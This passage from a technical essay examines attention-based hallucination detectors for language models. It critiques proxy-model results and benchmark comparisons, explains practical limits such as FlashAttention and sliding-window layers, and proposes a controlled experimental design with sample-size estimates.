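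Testing on a different dataset also helps, because a shortcut may not work there. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that published detectors and simple linear probes performed close to chance outside their training distribution.

### Attention from a model that didn't write the text

A model that rereads its own answer computes essentially the same attention weights as when it wrote it, while a different model computes different ones. This supports Chuang and colleagues' argument for having the model read its own text. A different model's attention can show how that model reads a sentence against the document, but not what the model that wrote the sentence attended to.

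To detect contextual hallucinations, it may be enough to use the attention of a model that reads the text but didn't write it. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* used seven open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, to read text written by other models. With classifiers trained on RAGTruth, all seven had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on its test set, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, and the size of the reading model made little difference.

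The comparison with ReDeEP overstates the value of reading attention from another model. The classifiers had over 10,000 labelled RAGTruth examples, and their inputs included a separate hallucination detector's score and the ratio of answer length to document length. The ReDeEP figures also match its published results for Llama-2-7B alone, while the proxy test pooled responses from six models. The proxy paper's results for each model can't resolve this mismatch, because its data had lost the models' names and it used artificial groups instead.

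In the paper, attention to the document and attention entropy account for over 88% of the classifier's feature importance. But each feature has a separate value for every head, so together they make up between 85% and 96% of the inputs. An 88% share of the importance is about what we would expect if they were no more useful than the other inputs.

The paper's table gives the gain from weighting heads as between 0.43 and 0.52 on the AUROC scale, so the plain mean must have scored near or below chance. The weights are all positive, but the method also uses labels to decide whether a high total signals a faithful answer or a hallucination. If the plain mean scored 0.25, reversing its direction would give 0.75, a gain of 0.50 without weighting any heads.

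Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, also found that an outside model could match or beat the model that wrote the text at detecting where a hallucination starts, even when the outside model was smaller. They used hidden states instead of attention, and their test sets contained only 57 to 707 hallucination starts.

A proxy model is less promising for detecting factual errors, because SAT Probe seems to work largely by detecting names unfamiliar to the model. A name may be familiar to only one of the two models, the proxy or the one that wrote the answer. A direct test would run the same detector on both models' attention to the same answers, separately for questions with and without a document.

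### Models that don't provide the weights

Developers of closed models don't expose attention weights, so these detectors can be used on those models' output only through a proxy. With open models, the obstacle is often the software. The basic method stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head, which takes about 33 GB for 4,000 tokens and 1,024 heads at two bytes per weight.

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that faster implementations avoid storing the full attention matrix. FlashAttention-2, for example, processes it in small blocks. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning off the returned attention weights to use its optimized attention function. PyTorch can also return weights averaged over heads, which would remove the differences between heads that per-head features depend on.

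But a detector rarely needs the whole matrix. SAT Probe uses only the last token's weights, which take about 8 MB in the same example. A developer can leave the fast implementation on and recompute just those weights from the stored queries and keys.

Some architectures change what attention weights mean. In a *sliding-window* layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If the window is 1,000 tokens and the document has 3,000, a head can attend to at most the last third of the document at the start of the answer. After 1,000 tokens of answer, its attention to the document must be zero, whether the answer is faithful or not. An average over all heads would include these, so a study should at least separate them from heads with full attention.

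Gemma-2 alternates between sliding-window and full-attention layers. The proxy paper suggests that this concentrates attention to the document in the full-attention layers and makes their heads more informative, but it did not test this explanation separately.

Linear-attention layers usually compress earlier text into a running state of fixed size, without computing a softmax over tokens. They therefore lack the usual attention weights, and the features these detectors use don't exist for them. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) restricted its study of attention to eligible softmax layers. A detector for a model with both kinds of layer would need the same restriction, which leaves fewer heads to select from.

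### A fair test

A fair test would use one feature, one dataset and one classifier, and change only how the heads enter it. The feature could be the total attention to the supplied document, computed from the attention of the model that wrote the answers. For Llama-2 7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, the versions would be:

| Version | Inputs | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | Selected heads, to test whether fewer are enough |
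| Selected heads | 32 | Random heads, to test whether the selection matters |
| Random heads, same number per layer | 32 | Layer means, to test separate heads without selection |
| Layer means | 32 | Global mean, to test whether depth matters |
| Mean of the selected heads | 1 | Selected heads, to test whether separate coefficients help |
| Global mean | 1 | Mean of the selected heads, to test selection alone |

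Keeping 32 heads gives three of the versions the same number of coefficients, so the number of coefficients can't explain a difference between them. The researchers should repeat the test with 10 and 100 heads. They should also vary the training set from about 50 labelled answers to several thousand, because averages should do relatively better when labels are scarce.

Every version should get the same length and position features as extra inputs, and the baseline should be a classifier with only those features. All choices should be made using nested cross-validation. Human annotators should label the test answers, even if a model labels the training data. The final classifiers should then be tested on a second dataset that was not used for training or selection.

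The test set must also be large enough to detect the difference between two versions' scores. With 500 faithful and 500 unfaithful answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014. If the errors in two versions' scores correlate at 0.8, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.009, so the test could detect a gap of 0.02 but not one of 0.005. Answers about the same document are not independent, so the researchers should estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole documents.
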